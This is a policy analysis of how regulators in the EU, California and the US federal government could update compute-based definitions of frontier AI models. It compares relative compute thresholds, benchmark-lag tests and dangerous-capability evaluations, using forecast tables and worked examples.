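### The review of the 10^25 threshold

In January 2025, France asked the Commission to review the systemic-risk threshold urgently and update it by 2 August, when the duties for model providers would begin to apply, according to MLex. The threshold had not changed by that date. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

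In February 2026 the Commission put the review on its list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. An undated Commission page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review". National representatives on the AI Board met on 18 November, but the threshold is not among the subjects in Uuk's account of the meeting. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft delegated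 act.

The simplest revision would be for the Commission to raise the threshold tenfold, to California's 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 77 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 24 would exceed 10^26, so the change would exclude about two-thirds of the models covered. But they also forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. On these median figures, a tenfold increase would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years.

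If the threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still belong to the class under the wording of Article 51 if it matched the most advanced models. In practice, its provider would probably be free of the extra duties, because the European Commission tells providers below the threshold that it does not expect them to notify it or carry out the safety duties unless it has designated their model. The change would also help companies that modify a systemic-risk model without knowing its training compute. Their fallback limit is a third of the threshold, so it would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

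*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Companies would then at least know when to expect a decision.

### Up or down?

Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, but it does not specify whether to raise or lower it, which depends on what the threshold is for.

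The largest model of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act, was Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by the estimate that Kumar and Manning use. The threshold was therefore a fifth of the largest training run. If the leading models of late 2026 took about 10^27 FLOP, a fifth is now

0.2 × 10^27 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

which is twice California's threshold.

The aim could instead be to keep covering any model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, the threshold three years later should be

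10^25 / 2^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These two thresholds update the same number but differ by a factor of 160. The text supports the higher one, because it requires the Commission to reflect the state of the art and defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models. But legislators created the class because of systemic risk, and a model does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. The Commission could partly serve both aims by raising the compute threshold and adding a benchmark to cover efficient models that fall below it.

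### California advises itself

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on any changes to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and of the two classes of developer, but the legislature does not have to follow the advice. The first report is due within weeks and does not appear to have come out yet.

The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The Attorney General could have acted faster than the legislature, but also brings the cases for civil penalties, and companies could fairly have objected to the same official deciding whether they were covered and suing them.

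Changing the definition by statute is slow. California's statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat the matter as urgent. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore not ordinarily lead to a new threshold before January 2028.

SB 53 also gives the department a standard: the definition of a frontier model should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. As in the EU, this tests how a model ranks against others. The department must consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how complicated that is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two considerations favour a compute threshold over any test of capability. The third favours it less clearly, since outsiders have trouble checking the compute of a company that owns its data centres.

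New York and Illinois also put the 10^26-operation threshold in their statutes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services might be able to issue guidance on how to count operations, but changing the threshold is up to the legislature.

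### What Congress can leave to an agency

Starting in 1984, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous federal statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

Bullock and colleagues illustrate the difference with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of between a quarter of a horsepower and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the definition under *Chevron*. Today the court would choose the better reading itself. If Congress used "frontier model" in a statute without a number, an agency that set the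 threshold at 10^25 operations could face a similar lawsuit, with far more money at stake.

The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. Bullock and colleagues imagine a statute that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a kind of AI that reaches the best performance with little compute. If the department then adds a capability test, a court might rule that Congress never clearly authorised such a large extension.

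Congress can address both *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine by explicitly delegating the power to change the definition. The federal pesticide statute, for instance, defines "pest" to include any organism that the agency's administrator declares to be one (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023, *Defining "Frontier AI"*). After *Loper Bright*, an agency can still define a term if Congress has told it to. To satisfy the major questions doctrine, the statute should also name the kinds of change it allows, including a move from compute to some other measure.

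A statute that lets an agency change the definition should also state an aim, because Congress may not hand over its legislative power without an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test has been easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both in 1935, and kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A clause would probably pass if it let the Secretary of Commerce define frontier models by compute, capability or other technical measures, in order to identify those that could contribute to mass casualties. It would also give an unelected official a great deal of control over an industry, but that objection is more political than legal.

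These doctrines limit federal agencies. They did not prevent California from giving its Attorney General power over the definition, so the legislature removed that power by choice.

Agencies can be slow to use even a secure delegation. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates that this takes from six months to more than four years, with an average of one and a half years at the Department of Transportation and three and a half at the Food and Drug Administration. In 2025, forecasters expected the largest training run to grow about tenfold in a year and a half. Congress can speed up the process by requiring updates on a schedule or by letting a rule take effect before the agency receives comments. Agencies can also skip the procedure for good cause. One agency did this for decades to issue weekly limits on crop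 sales, because nobody could forecast the weather and the market a month ahead.

### A threshold tied to the largest training run

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by choosing a definition that moves without anyone amending it. The table compares three candidates.

| Definition | Certainty for developers | Cost of measurement | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute within a factor of ten of the largest run | Good, if a regulator publishes the figure before training starts | Low for most developers, but the regulator needs the leader's figure | Distillation avoids it, as it avoids a fixed threshold |
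| Benchmark results no more than a year behind the best | Poor before training, and uncertain near the line afterwards | Fairly low | Easy, by holding scores down |
| Dangerous capability, by a public body's tests | Poor until specialists have finished testing | High | Harder if the body runs the tests itself |

Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set a relative compute threshold by looking up the largest existing model and covering every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of about six to 35.

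This is much steadier than the count for a fixed threshold. The two are easy to compare wrongly, though, because the headline figures for fixed thresholds are running totals. The next table puts everything on a yearly basis by subtracting each year's median total from the next year's.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
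| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

In 2025 the relative threshold covers twice as many new models as California's fixed threshold of 10^26, and it does not cover clearly fewer until 2027. Over all four years it covers about 60 models, compared with 81 under California's threshold. If models stay in the class once they enter it, a regulator's workload still grows every year.

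Part of the steadiness also comes from Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers would keep dividing compute between larger and smaller models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. That assumption almost guarantees a stable number of models near the top. The historical counts varied more, from seven models in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

A developer can apply this definition only if it knows the size of the largest run, which may be a competitor's secret. The regulator would have to collect the figures, find a way to verify them, and publish a threshold. According to Uuk, civil society groups have already urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers report about compute. A developer's status could also change during training. If the largest run is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer that starts a run of 6 × 10^25 is above the threshold. If a rival then finishes a model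 with 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the developer drops below it. Fixing each model's status on the day its training starts would solve this.

A more serious weakness is that one company's spending decides whether other companies' models count as frontier. If one laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP while its competitors stay at 3 × 10^26, its model becomes the only one in the class, even though the others are as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between relative and fixed thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its distance from the frontier. It is hard to see why distance would matter to the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons.

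### A year behind the best

Brundage and colleagues use a definition based on performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. It would cover a distilled model that a compute threshold misses. To put it into law, a regulator would have to choose benchmarks, record the best results from twelve months earlier and cover any new model that equals them. Most developers run public benchmarks anyway, so the extra burden would be small.

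The trouble is near the line, where the law needs precision. If last year's best model answered 96% of a 200-question test correctly, the standard error of that score is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 200) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. A new model with 94% might be just as good. Leading models tend to bunch together near the top of a benchmark once it becomes too easy, and then a regulator has to replace it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, cites this saturation and turnover as reasons not to rely fully on benchmarks, and asks for a capability test as an option alongside compute. If the developer could choose between them, though, it would presumably pick whichever test left its model out.

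Developers usually have an incentive to inflate benchmark scores. A legal threshold based on those scores would instead give developers near it an incentive to lower them, and they could easily train their models to fail known questions. Regulators could use secret questions and run the tests themselves, but then a developer could not be sure whether the law covered it until the regulator told it.

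### Tests of dangerous capability

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that Congress should have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, write a "dynamic definition". CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. Congress could make these updates binding without passing a new statute each time. It already defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a book of standards, and that definition changes when new editions come out. Federal agencies cannot do this in their own regulations, which must specify the version of a standard they adopt.

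Maldonado cites the EU's high-impact capabilities as a precedent, but the EU defines those by how a model ranks against others, and a test of danger would select different models. Heron, which could help with a biological weapon but trailed an older rival, would drop out of a strict rank-based class but remain in CAISI's. Covering dangerous models whatever their rank is the main attraction of the proposal, which fits the purpose of these laws better than the other two replacements.

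A standard based on what a model can do is also the most expensive to apply. Finding out whether a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and sometimes trials with human participants. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try, since the same model can do far better with good tools than without them. A developer that puts little effort into testing its own model could truthfully report that it found nothing. CAISI could reduce this problem by testing models itself, but it would need access to them and enough staff to keep up.

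### Testing a model to learn whether the law requires a test

A capability definition can also make it hard for developers to know in advance whether a duty applies to them. Suppose a law requires developers to evaluate a model for biological risks if it can give a novice substantial help with a weapon. A developer cannot know whether its model meets that description until it has done roughly the evaluation the law would require. A developer that skips the evaluation may be breaking the law without knowing it, so in effect every developer has to pay for one, including those with harmless models that the definition was supposed to spare.

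A capability test works even less well for duties that begin before training, because developers generally cannot measure capabilities until a model exists. A requirement to protect the weights from theft during training, for example, must apply before anyone can test the finished model. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 tried to solve this problem by using the performance one could "reasonably" expect from the planned compute. That standard can be applied before training, but it again depends on compute. Bullock and colleagues warn that under a similar federal statute, companies could challenge an agency's yearly compute figures unless Congress had expressly authorised the agency to set them.

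A cheap test can come before the expensive one. Say that developers release 300 general-purpose models in a year, and that a full set of dangerous-capability tests costs $400,000 per model. Testing all of them costs $120 million. If a $2,000 screening test first narrows the field to 30, the total is

300 × $2,000 + 30 × $400,000 = $12.6 million

These figures are invented, but any screen that costs much less than the full tests and excludes most models would save a lot of money. The screen could be a short benchmark or a low compute threshold, backed by a power like the EU's to designate models that it misses. If CAISI did all the testing, developers would not bear the cost, but a screen would still be needed, because someone would have to decide which developers must hand over their models before anyone knew what those models could do.
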